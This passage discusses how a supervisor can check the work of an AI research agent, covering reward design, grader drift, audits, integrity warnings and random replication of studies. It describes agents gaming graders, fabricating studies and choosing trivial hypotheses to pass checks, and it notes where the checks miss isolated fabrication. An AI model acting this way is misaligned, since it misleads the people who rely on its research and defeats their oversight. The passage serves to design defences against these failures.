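The simplest safeguard is to use methodology norms to accept or reject work but leave them out of the reward. Passing is then better evidence of sound work, because the agent hasn't been trained to pass. However, the supervisor gives up improvements like those Goel and colleagues achieved, and has to reject more work. A compromise is to reward the agent for following some norms and reserve others for auditing. All the norms can remain public as long as the agent doesn't know which checks the supervisor will run on a given study.

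Developers who do reward compliance should watch for the point where training stops helping. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger one from a different model family. It tracks the share of criteria that the training grader marks as satisfied but the stronger grader rejects. If that share grows, it suggests that the model is learning to get credit from the training grader for criteria it hasn't met. To counter this, the paper leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the rubric keeps changing. The stronger grader can also be wrong, so people still need to check some of the answers.

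The audit experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that checking an agent's work against its files makes it harder to imitate good scientific practice. Such checks require secure records and time to read them, and they do not detect a dull question or a badly chosen dataset.

Jiang and colleagues also recommend that a paper with an integrity warning should not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. This stops reviewers from raising concerns and then ignoring them, but false alarms would hold up many real papers. In their test, o3 flagged 82% of fabricated papers and 45% of real ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers were fabricated, it would flag about 82 of those and 404 real papers, so five in six warnings would be false. Authors would need a way to appeal.

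Random replication gives the supervisor evidence that does not depend on the agent's report. After the agent submits its studies, the supervisor picks some at random and repeats each one on new data. If 10% of an agent's 1,000 studies are fabricated, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only one study is fabricated, the chance of picking it is 5%. Random replication is therefore much better at exposing habitual fabrication than isolated cases. It suits the example study, where new questions are easy to obtain, but not a twenty-year study of diet. If the supervisor also rewards successful replication, the agent may choose trivial hypotheses that are certain to replicate.

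The replications also let a supervisor measure how well passing the checks predicts that a study will replicate. Suppose the supervisor repeats 200 studies from before the agent was trained to comply with the rules and 200 from afterwards, with these results.

| | Passed the checks | Replicated, among those that passed | Replicated, among those that failed | Replicated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
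| Before training | 100 of 200 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| After training | 180 of 200 | 55% | 40% | 53.5% |

The pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, but the research is no better. Anyone who looked only at compliance would think the training had worked. To notice the problem, the supervisor needs replications of studies that failed the checks as well as those that passed, and needs new ones whenever the agent or the grader changes. After training, only 20 of the replicated studies had failed the checks, too few to estimate their replication rate well, so the supervisor should replicate a larger share of the failed studies than of the passed ones.
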